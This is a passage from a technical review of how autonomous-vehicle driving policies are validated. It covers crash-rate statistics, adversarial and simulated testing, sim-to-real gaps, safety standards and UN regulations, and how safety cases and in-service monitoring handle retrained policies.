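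Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. Feng and colleagues removed every step in which a crash was not possible in the near term and joined the remaining steps together, which is why the method is called "dense". In a related task where the network was trained only to cause crashes, they discarded 99.3% of steps and 80.5% of episodes. Collecting data with a fixed policy also proved important. When the learning network collected its own data, crashes became more frequent during training, but the resulting testbed underestimated the natural crash rate.

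The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. The researchers calculated the natural-traffic figures for the track tests.

| Setting | Tests in natural traffic | Tests with the trained testbed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
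| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 |

On the short highway, the tested vehicle crashed in 0.32% of testbed runs. After weighting, the estimate matched the rate of 1.58 crashes per 10 million runs in simulated natural traffic. That natural rate came from only about 37 crashes in 234 million runs, so the agreement is no more precise than about 27%. Comparisons of individual crash types use even fewer crashes.

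The match between the two rates also doesn't validate the traffic model, because both come from the same simulator. In *Nature*, Feng and colleagues define "unbiased" as having the same expected result as their natural driving environment. That environment includes moving vehicles and different road shapes but leaves out factors such as weather. The same testbed worked on another simulated vehicle without retraining. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) later applied dense reinforcement learning to adaptive testbeds.

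### How many runs are enough

If a policy has no crashes in $n$ independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate is the value of $p$ for which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If no run ends in a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate is 5.8% after 50 runs and 1.5% after 200. A single crash in 200 runs raises the bound to about 2.35%. Supporting a limit of 1% takes 299 runs without a crash. Supporting the limit derived earlier from human driving, 0.2 crashes per million left turns, would take about 15 million.

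These bounds apply only to the traffic in the test, and they require independent runs. If a simulator repeats the same scene with no randomness, 200 clean runs provide no more evidence than one.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to road miles. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a rate no higher than that takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. If the cars have fatal crashes at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) likewise say that meaningful crash rates require hundreds of millions of miles of driving, if not billions.

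Testing for outcomes less serious than death takes far less driving. At the human rates in *Driving to Safety*, about 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, would be enough to show that a policy matches human drivers on that measure. Waymo's 7.1 million driverless miles could therefore support a comparison with human drivers on crashes and injuries, but not on deaths. A major software update weakens such evidence because the earlier version drove the miles.

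Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed, but the result then relies partly on a traffic model instead of road evidence. For fatal crashes, the team also needs a model of how impact speed and the type of victim affect the chance of death.

### Metrics and their traps

A vehicle that waits too long and one that hits a pedestrian lower the success rate equally, so reports should list collisions, road departures and timeouts separately. Collision rates also depend on the denominator. If one policy drives at 12 m/s and another at 6 m/s, and both crash once per 100 km, the slower one has half as many crashes per hour. Crashes per km or per completed trip give a fairer comparison.

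A policy can reduce crashes by driving slowly, which is a benefit but not evidence of better decisions. To separate the effect of speed from that of decision-making, researchers can train each method with several cost limits and compare crash rates at the same average speed. To describe crash severity, they should report how often crashes occur in each range of impact speeds, as well as the average impact speed.

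Engineers can use the restart test described earlier, in which a strong planner takes over before the crash, to count avoidable collisions. This count depends on the planner and the restart point, so engineers should also publish the total number of collisions.

The spread of results across random seeds shows how reliable the training method is. Suppose five training runs produce policies with crash rates of 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 34%, each measured over 200 episodes. The average is 8%, although no run had a crash rate near that. Treating the 1,000 episodes as independent understates the standard error as 0.9 percentage points, whereas calculating it from the variation between runs gives 6.5 points. The team will release only one policy and has to test that one thoroughly, but the 34% result suggests that the next retraining could also produce a policy that crashes often.

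### Pedestrians that learn with the car

Collision rates also depend on how the other road users behave. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty* (Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues, 2026) trained a car together with 12 simulated pedestrians, who learned when to go and when to wait. Each pedestrian also had a tendency to jaywalk that was hidden from the car. The researchers compared this car with one trained among scripted pedestrians who never waited, and tested both cars with both kinds of pedestrian over 500 episodes.

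| Car trained with | Pedestrians in the test | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted pedestrians | Scripted | 65% | 20% |
| Scripted pedestrians | Learned | 65% | 16% |
| Learning pedestrians | Scripted | 76% | 16% |
| Learning pedestrians | Learned | 78% | 14% |

The paper's main claim is that training the car and pedestrians together reduced collisions by 30%, from 20% to 14%. But that comparison changes both the car and the pedestrians. The learned pedestrians wait when the car approaches fast, and this alone lowered the original car's collision rate from 20% to 16%. When both cars were tested with the same scripted pedestrians, the new car's collision rate was 16% and the original's was 20%, a reduction of a fifth. If the episodes are independent, this 4-point difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the evidence for fewer collisions is weak. It is much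 clearer that the new car reaches its goal more often, with the rate rising from 65% to 76%.

Pedestrians who crossed away from the crosswalk accounted for 13% of crossings and 62% of collisions. The car averaged 8.1 m/s within 3 metres of them, close to its top speed of 8.3 m/s, compared with 5.4 m/s near crosswalk users. It apparently didn't anticipate these crossings. But when the researchers removed them, the collision rate fell only from 16% to 15%. It should have fallen much further if these crossings caused most collisions. Some of the same pedestrians may have collided with the car at crosswalks instead.

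The policy also can't fail by leaving the road, because the simulator puts the car back and reduces its speed to 30%. The simulator counts a collision whenever the centres of the car and a pedestrian come within 1.5 metres, at any speed. Aryan and colleagues used one invented map and a fixed set of test seeds, and they state that the 14% is a relative improvement, not a safety guarantee. Their pedestrians help expose hidden intentions, but a policy that passes with them still needs to be tested against pedestrians who don't wait.

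### From the simulator to a real vehicle

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reports a similar effect in CARLA. Pedestrians with human limits on perception, decision timing and movement had fewer collisions than CARLA's standard pedestrians under the same conditions. A policy's collision rate can therefore change when only the pedestrian model changes. Engineers have to compare simulated road users with recorded ones to judge which rate is closer to reality. According to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), the simulations at Mcity, a test track in Michigan, use data from instrumented intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit. A crash rate based on such data may not apply in a city where people drive and cross the street differently.

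Small errors in the vehicle model can matter too. In the earlier braking example, the car stopped 2.7 metres short of the obstacle. If the real car's computer and brakes add 0.2 s to the reaction delay, it travels 3 metres further before braking and hits the obstacle at 2.1 m/s. A policy trained in a simulator that omits this delay may have learned to leave no more margin than the delay uses up.

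Feng and colleagues tested a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a physical track while a simulator fed virtual traffic to the car's software. This setup allows many crashes without damage. To reach the stated precision in 156 highway tests and 117 urban ones, the car must have crashed into virtual vehicles in at least about a sixth of the highway tests and a fifth of the urban ones. The method covers the real car's steering, braking and computing delays. It provides much less evidence about whether the sensors would detect a real car in rain or low sun, because the other cars were simulated.

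Before relying on a simulated crash rate, a team should run the same scenes in the simulator and on the track and compare stopping distances, delays and smallest gaps. If the real car repeatedly comes closer to other vehicles than the simulator predicted, the team has to correct the simulator and repeat every stage that used it. Separate tests with physical targets, such as soft dummy cars and pedestrians, can then check the car's perception system, which virtual traffic bypasses.

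## Using the results as evidence under automated-driving standards

Before a vehicle goes on sale, its manufacturer has to use test results to build a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Standards and laws on automated driving mostly specify what the manufacturer must show and leave the training method open. A manufacturer may therefore use adversarial training, but doing so does not in itself count as evidence of safety.

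### The voluntary standards

Seven documents cover most of the ground. Companies follow them voluntarily unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

| Document | Published | Subject | Question for a learned driving policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | What happens if the computer running the policy corrupts a command? |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Hazards without a fault | When does a working policy choose a dangerous action? |
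| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | AI in road vehicles | Do the training data and the network meet their safety requirements? |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Design and validation of automated driving systems | Is the whole vehicle safe, including its fallback? |
| ISO 34502 | 2022 | Scenario-based evaluation | Which foreseeable scenarios has the team tested? |
| UL 4600 | First edition, 2020 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Is the argument complete, and what would refute it? |
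| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 | Cybersecurity | Who could tamper with sensors or messages, and how? |

Most of the failures that a traffic adversary finds are hazards that occur while every component is working as built, so they belong under ISO 21448. For example, the network may accelerate because it has learned to misjudge short gaps. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a memory error that turns a braking command into acceleration.

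ISO 34502 groups dangerous scenarios by whether they arise from traffic, perception or vehicle control. These groups correspond closely to traffic adversaries, observation adversaries and the extra forces that Pinto and colleagues applied to their simulated robots. However, the standard leaves out cybersecurity and covers only limited-access highways, so a team working on left turns can use its method but can't claim to conform to it.

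All seven documents set goals or processes, and none requires a particular learning algorithm. ISO/PAS 8800 is the most relevant because it treats robustness as a property of an AI component that can affect safety. A team can present adversarial training as its method for achieving robustness but must still show that the training worked.

### The binding rules in October 2026

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, recognize each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes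 the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the global technical regulation as a non-binding template, so each country must decide whether to put it into its own law.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them do. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports 62 members, so 13 objections would block the regulation. That seems unlikely, because the members that voted in June were unanimous. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted in June that the rules would enter into force within about a month, which was wrong for this regulation.

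The rules cover systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which the vehicle is meant to drive), including systems that can ask a person to take over. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the manufacturer's main duties: an audited safety management system, credible test methods, a safety case, monitoring of vehicles in service, and on-board data storage. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes the draft under six headings. Neither list includes a training method, so adversarial training appears to be neither required for approval nor an obstacle to it.

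The EU already has Regulation 2022/1426, whose fifth recital (on EUR-Lex) calls for documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its life. The recital also calls for criteria to assess results from virtual toolchains, the linked simulation programs used in testing. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN regulation to its approval rules soon after adoption.

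Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act does not prescribe a training method. As of 2025, the government planned to bring it fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA has studied how 81 existing vehicle standards could apply to automated vehicles and is now updating its voluntary guidance. The website GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation documents, lists safety cases and advanced testing methods among the guidance's proposed chapters. The comment period runs until July 2027.

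China is preparing a mandatory national standard. In June 2026, Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) quoted the industry ministry as saying it was speeding up the drafting, but 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, reported on the same day that drafting had finished and approval was under way. The standard is to add test scenarios and more detailed requirements to the global text. China's representative had described a more detailed national rule at a UN meeting in January, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

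### Discovered failures as unknown hazards

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the team knows about them. When an adversary finds a new kind of crash, it turns an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one. Engineers can then change the policy, add a filter rule or exclude the situation from the operational design domain. This is the most natural use of adversarial training in a safety case, because the adversary is good at finding failures.

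The team also has to argue that few unknown hazards remain. Suppose fresh adversaries cause 500 avoidable crashes, which engineers sort into 30 types, five of which occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard way to judge what a sample has missed, puts the chance that the next crash is a new type at 5/500, or 1%.

The estimate assumes that each crash is an independent draw from the same search. Kuutti and colleagues found that an attacker tends to settle on one way of causing crashes in each training run, so the 500 crashes need to come from many separate runs. The 1% also describes only what this search would find, so if no adversary controls a cyclist, the estimate gives no information about cyclists, however many crashes the team collects.

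### Avoidable attacks and the competent and careful driver

The UN rules require an automated system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Both this benchmark and the avoidability limits used in adversarial training concern whether someone could have prevented the crash, but they assume different drivers, so the limits can't simply stand in for the benchmark.

The table extends the earlier braking example, again with braking at 7.6 m/s². The reaction times are illustrative.

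| Driver | Approach speed | Reaction time | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated controller | 15 m/s | 0.5 s | 22.3 m |
| Human driver | 15 m/s | 1.5 s | 37.3 m |
| Human driver who slows near parked vans | 9 m/s | 1.5 s | 18.8 m |

If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the controller can stop but the faster human can't, so a test against the faster human would excuse an automated vehicle that hit the pedestrian even though it could have braked in time. At 20 metres, only the human who slowed down can stop. As in the earlier parked-van example, a fair comparison has to start before the vehicle chooses its approach speed.

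The benchmark also affects the crash-rate limit. The earlier limit of 0.2 crashes per million left turns came from all police-reported crashes, including those of drunk, distracted and speeding drivers. If such drivers do 10% of the driving but cause half of the crashes, the remaining drivers crash at $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ times the average rate, and the limit falls to 0.11 per million turns. Both shares are assumptions that real crash data would have to replace, but matching the average driver is not enough.

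Regulators have not settled how to measure the benchmark. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal for the UN guidance document would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the benchmark, with allowance for national differences. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the responsible working party was still reviewing the document in September 2026 and that assessment of the benchmark is on the agenda for a December meeting. A developer therefore has some freedom to choose the driver its system is compared with, so an assessor should check whether the conclusion changes with a faster-reacting or more cautious driver.

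### The filter as a requirement that engineers can verify

It is hard to verify that a neural network "drives carefully". A safety filter can enforce a rule with defined quantities, such as this invented one for the left turn:

> The ego vehicle shall not enter the oncoming lane unless it will leave the lane at least 1 second before any oncoming car arrives, even if that car accelerates at 2 m/s² up to 20 m/s.

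Suppose the ego vehicle needs 4 seconds to cross and the oncoming car is travelling at 15 m/s. The required gap is the distance the oncoming car could travel in 5 seconds. It travels 43.8 metres in the first 2.5 seconds while accelerating to 20 m/s, then another 50 metres at that speed in the remaining 2.5 seconds, for a total of 93.8 metres. If the measured position can be wrong by up to 3 metres, the filter must require a measured gap of at least 96.8 metres.

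Engineers can check this rule by calculation for every speed, confirm the crossing time on a track and look for violations in driving records, all without knowing how the policy chose its action. This makes the filter the easiest part of the system to present as evidence.

The guarantee holds only if the filter's assumptions about braking, data and other drivers are correct. If an error makes the oncoming car appear 15 metres further away than it is, a measured gap of 96.8 metres is really 81.8 metres, and the 1-second margin shrinks to 0.4 seconds. With an error of 25 metres, the car can arrive before the ego vehicle has left the lane, even though the software would still pass every check against its written requirement.

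The rule also specifies when the vehicle may enter, but not what it should do if a pedestrian blocks the road it is turning into. The UN rules require a safe fallback, and stopping across the oncoming lane is a poor one. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain asked in October 2026 how to define a safe stopped condition, among other questions. Britain also found requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, so a manufacturer may have to propose its own test and persuade the authority that it is adequate.

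### Simulation results and the credibility of the simulator

The UN rules accept evidence from simulation, track tests and public roads, but manufacturers must show that each method is credible. A June 2026 proposal to amend the global technical regulation, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. Similar assessments already exist for less automated vehicles. UN Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

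For the left turn, the track comparisons described earlier can supply part of this evidence, but the team must also state the range of conditions in which the simulator and the real car agree. Adversarial testing makes this harder because the adversary searches for extreme conditions. Suppose 200 track tests show that the simulator predicts straight-line stopping distances to within 0.3 metres. The adversary then finds a crash in which the ego vehicle brakes hard while turning. The tyres must provide braking and cornering force together, which none of the 200 tests measured, so the simulated crash might not happen on a real road. The simulated vehicle could also avoid a crash that would happen on a real road.

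A good average match between simulation and reality is therefore weak support for results in edge cases. The comparison with track tests has to include a sample of the crashes and near misses the adversary found, because it may have produced them by exploiting an error in the simulator.

### Deliberate attacks on sensors and messages

A distortion that an attacker introduces is a cybersecurity problem under ISO/SAE 21434, even if the same distortion could arise by accident. The team has to identify how an attacker could cause it and judge how feasible the attack is, considering the expertise, access and equipment required.

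Fan and colleagues' observation adversary has full access to the driving network and can alter every entry of its input. A real attacker with that much access could probably send commands to the brakes directly. Robustness to the simulated attack matters for cybersecurity only if a more limited attack, such as false radio messages or a light aimed at a camera, can produce a similar distortion. A safety case would need tests that link each physical attack to a value of the perturbation bound ε.

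Attacks also have no stable natural frequency because, unlike bad weather, they may become more common within days of an engineer publishing a weakness. A team can estimate how much harm an attack would do and how hard it is to carry out, but multiplying the result by a past attack rate won't give a reliable forecast.

### Why robustness is not a residual risk level

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures. For the left turn, it is the sum over situations $i$ of how often each occurs and how likely a crash is when it does:

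$$\text{crashes per million turns} = \sum_i f_i\, p_i$$

$f_i$ is the number of times situation $i$ occurs per million turns, and $p_i$ is the probability of a crash each time it occurs. The numbers below are invented, and the rows don't overlap.

| Situation | Occurrences per million turns | Crash probability each time | Crashes per million turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car accelerates late | 100 | 0.05% | 0.05 |
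| Pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle | 20 | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| All other turns | About 1,000,000 | 0.000005% | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.14 |

Adversarial training mainly lowers $p_i$. If it reduces the crash probability after a late acceleration from 0.5% to 0.05%, it removes 0.45 crashes per million turns. But it doesn't change $f_i$, which depends on real traffic. If late accelerations are four times as common in another city, that row rises to 0.20 and the total to 0.29. A policy with the same $p_i$ in both cities would then meet a limit of 0.2 in the first but exceed it in the second.

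The row for all other turns is a separate problem because supporting its figure would take about 60 million crash-free runs. By comparison, about 6,000 crash-free runs with a late acceleration would support the 0.05% figure at 95% confidence. An adversary offers little help with the other turns because they contain no attack. Even strong adversarial results therefore leave more than a third of the estimated risk to be supported by other evidence.

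Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft UN rules emphasize a safety case over a single pass-or-fail performance metric. The manufacturer therefore has to justify its own limit for the total, and the assumptions behind that limit become part of the evidence.

### A fragment of a safety case

The following fragment uses the same invented numbers. Its main claim is that the ego vehicle can make unprotected left turns without unreasonable risk at mapped urban junctions, in dry weather and daylight. Four smaller claims support it, each with its own evidence: the team has found the important hazards, the filter blocks entry into short gaps, the vehicle leaves the oncoming lane in time, and the remaining crash rate is below the limit.

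| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that defeats it | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team knows the important hazards | Fresh adversaries found 30 crash types, and new types are now rare | No adversary controlled a cyclist | A search with cyclists, plus near misses recorded on roads |
| The filter blocks entry into short gaps | Calculations for all permitted speeds, plus track tests | In low sun, position errors reach 25 m | Sensor tests in low sun, or a design domain that excludes it |
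| The vehicle leaves the lane within 4 s | Timed turns on a track | A pedestrian blocks the exit road | Tests with blocked exits and a rule that checks the exit first |
| Crashes stay below 0.2 per million turns | Weighted simulation tests give 0.14 | A careful driver's rate is 0.11 | A safer system, or data that justify a different limit |

A defeated claim can be restored only by evidence that addresses the specific doubt about it. For example, if the simulated position error never exceeded 3 metres, another million simulated turns would not restore the claim about short gaps.

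The doubt about low sun also applies to the last claim, because the estimate of 0.14 assumed a working filter. The team may multiply the failure rates of the policy and the filter only if it can show that the causes of those failures are independent. If the policy makes a dangerous choice in 1% of hazardous turns and the filter misses 1% of dangerous choices, multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.01%. But if both receive the same false position in one of every 1,000 hazardous turns, and that position is enough to cause a crash, the joint failure rate is at least 0.1%, ten times as high.

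The last row shows a different kind of problem. The team compared a valid crash rate with the average driver's rate instead of the careful driver's. Under the invented benchmark, the vehicle should not be released, and more simulation would only confirm that more precisely.

### What retraining invalidates

A safety case describes a particular version of a system. The table gives reasonable defaults for deciding which evidence lapses after a change.

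| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that can remain valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Crash rates, attack results, speed and completion rates | Scenario library, traffic data, filter proof |
| New filter setting | Filter proof, whole-vehicle crash rates | Traffic data, component tests of sensors |
| New camera or perception software | Position-error bounds, filter tests that used them, crash rates | Braking tests, traffic data |
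| Different brakes, tyres or vehicle | Stopping distances, crossing times, filter settings, crash rates | Scenario library, most traffic data |
| New city or higher speed limit | Traffic frequencies, driver benchmark, crash rates | Component tests whose conditions still apply |

The filter proof still applies after retraining if the filter's inputs, calculations and authority over the vehicle stay the same, because the proof holds for any policy. The team can reuse the old attacks as a regression test, but it also has to train new adversaries against the new policy.

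Engineers might hope to carry over the old crash rate because retraining changed the policy only slightly. Suppose the old and new policies face the same simulated turns, with the same random events. In every turn where they take identical actions, the outcome is identical, so

$$|p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}| \le q$$

where $q$ is the share of turns in which their actions differ at any point. To keep the change below 0.05 crashes per million turns by this argument, they may differ in at most one turn in 20 million. Retraining usually alters nearly every output of a neural network by a small amount, so $q$ will be close to 1 and the bound becomes useless. The team needs new tests, although it can concentrate them on the turns where the two policies differ most.

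A regulator has to decide how often to repeat its own assessment. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system in October 2026 that would cover data, model development, validation, change control and monitoring, partly to avoid re-approval of model updates. Manufacturers could then fix a dangerous weakness without waiting for another review. But an audit of the process can't show that a particular new driving policy is safe. A workable compromise would let manufacturers release updates that pass agreed tests against fresh and held-out adversaries, and require another review when the filter, the sensors or the operational design domain changes.

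Britain has raised the related possibility of a supplier getting approval for an automated driving system as a separate unit, then installing it in several vehicle types. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this could avoid repeated assessments, but information could be withheld and legal responsibility could be unclear. The vehicle matters a great deal for a learned policy. For example, a safety filter that assumes braking at 6 m/s² loses its guarantee in a heavier vehicle that can brake at only 5 m/s².

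### What vehicles in service must report

Monitoring only crashes would leave errors in the safety case undetected for a long time. In the example with frequent late accelerations, the vehicle crashes 0.29 times per million turns, or about once in 3.4 million turns. Counting late accelerations would reveal the wrong traffic assumption much sooner. Over 100,000 turns, the vehicles would record about 40 late accelerations where the safety case predicts 10, far more than chance would explain.

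For this left turn, vehicles should report

- how often oncoming cars accelerate late, and how close they come
- how often the filter changes an action or finds no permitted one
- position errors, checked afterwards against better measurements
- crossing times, and any stop inside the oncoming lane
- crashes and near misses that match no known type

Engineers can use the first item to update $f_i$ in the risk sum, and the next two to check the filter's assumptions. Unfamiliar near misses should go to the adversary's designer, who can widen the search to include them. If late accelerations are four times as common as assumed, the team must also recalculate the risk and, if it exceeds the limit, restrict the vehicle until a fix is ready. Adding the events to the next training run isn't enough, because vehicles already on the road would keep driving with the old policy.

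The European Commission's proposed amendments to the UN rules have a similar aim. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they include measurable incident classes, indicators of danger before a crash, a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, and explicit steps from a finding to corrective action and a review of the approval.

The Commission also presented a test of two such indicators on recorded human driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead, separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous by that measure than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both indicators are useful for spotting trends but unreliable for judging individual events automatically. A threshold that flagged even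 10% of normal turns would produce 100,000 false alarms per million normal turns. Headway also describes cars in the same lane, so left turns need an indicator based on crossing paths.

End-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions, make these reports harder to investigate. Japan has asked the UN group to consider specific requirements for such systems, saying that their decisions are hard to understand and their failures are hard to reproduce. An adversarial simulator can replay an encounter with small changes to show which of them lead to a crash, but the cause inside the network may remain unknown.

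### Developers' safety cases and the dispute over simulation

Waymo and Aurora have both published frameworks for their safety cases. In its 2021 framework, Aurora argues that its vehicles must be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes how the company combines several kinds of evidence to decide whether a release has unreasonable risk. Neither framework rests its main claim on an adversarially trained policy. Both describe the structure of the argument rather than the full evidence, so outsiders can't tell how much adversarial simulation contributed to a particular release.

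Waymo's 2017 safety report, *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving*, describes a similar approach for left turns. Engineers recreated a junction in Mesa, Arizona, and varied the speed of oncoming vehicles and the timing of the lights to check that Waymo's vehicle still found a safe gap. This technique, which they called fuzzing, generates many variations of a real situation but doesn't require an opponent that learns from the policy's mistakes.

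Koopman, who led the writing of UL 4600, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that finding and fixing surprises one at a time may never produce an acceptably safe vehicle, because there may be too many rare situations. Suppose a million situations each cause a crash once in a trillion turns. Together they cause one crash per million turns, and fixing 10,000 of them lowers that rate by only 1%. An adversary speeds up this search, but it finds only situations that the simulator can represent.

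Supporters of simulation can reply that road testing is worse. Establishing a fatality rate would take decades or centuries of driving by Kalra and Paddock's figures, and a road test can't repeatedly send pedestrians in front of a moving car. Adversarial training may also improve a policy's response to a family of related situations. A policy that learns to leave larger gaps, for example, could avoid many crashes that nobody listed. Koopman's example assumes that each fix helps with only one situation, and testing a given policy against held-out adversaries can show whether that is true.

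The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. A single crash that engineers reproduce on a track refutes the claim that the vehicle handles that situation safely, but a million simulated turns without a crash support a low crash rate only to the extent that the simulator and its traffic resemble the road. Simulation should therefore carry more weight as a reason to delay a release than as a reason to approve one. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA is similarly cautious about the new UN rules, regarding them as the start of an evolving framework rather than final proof that the technology works.
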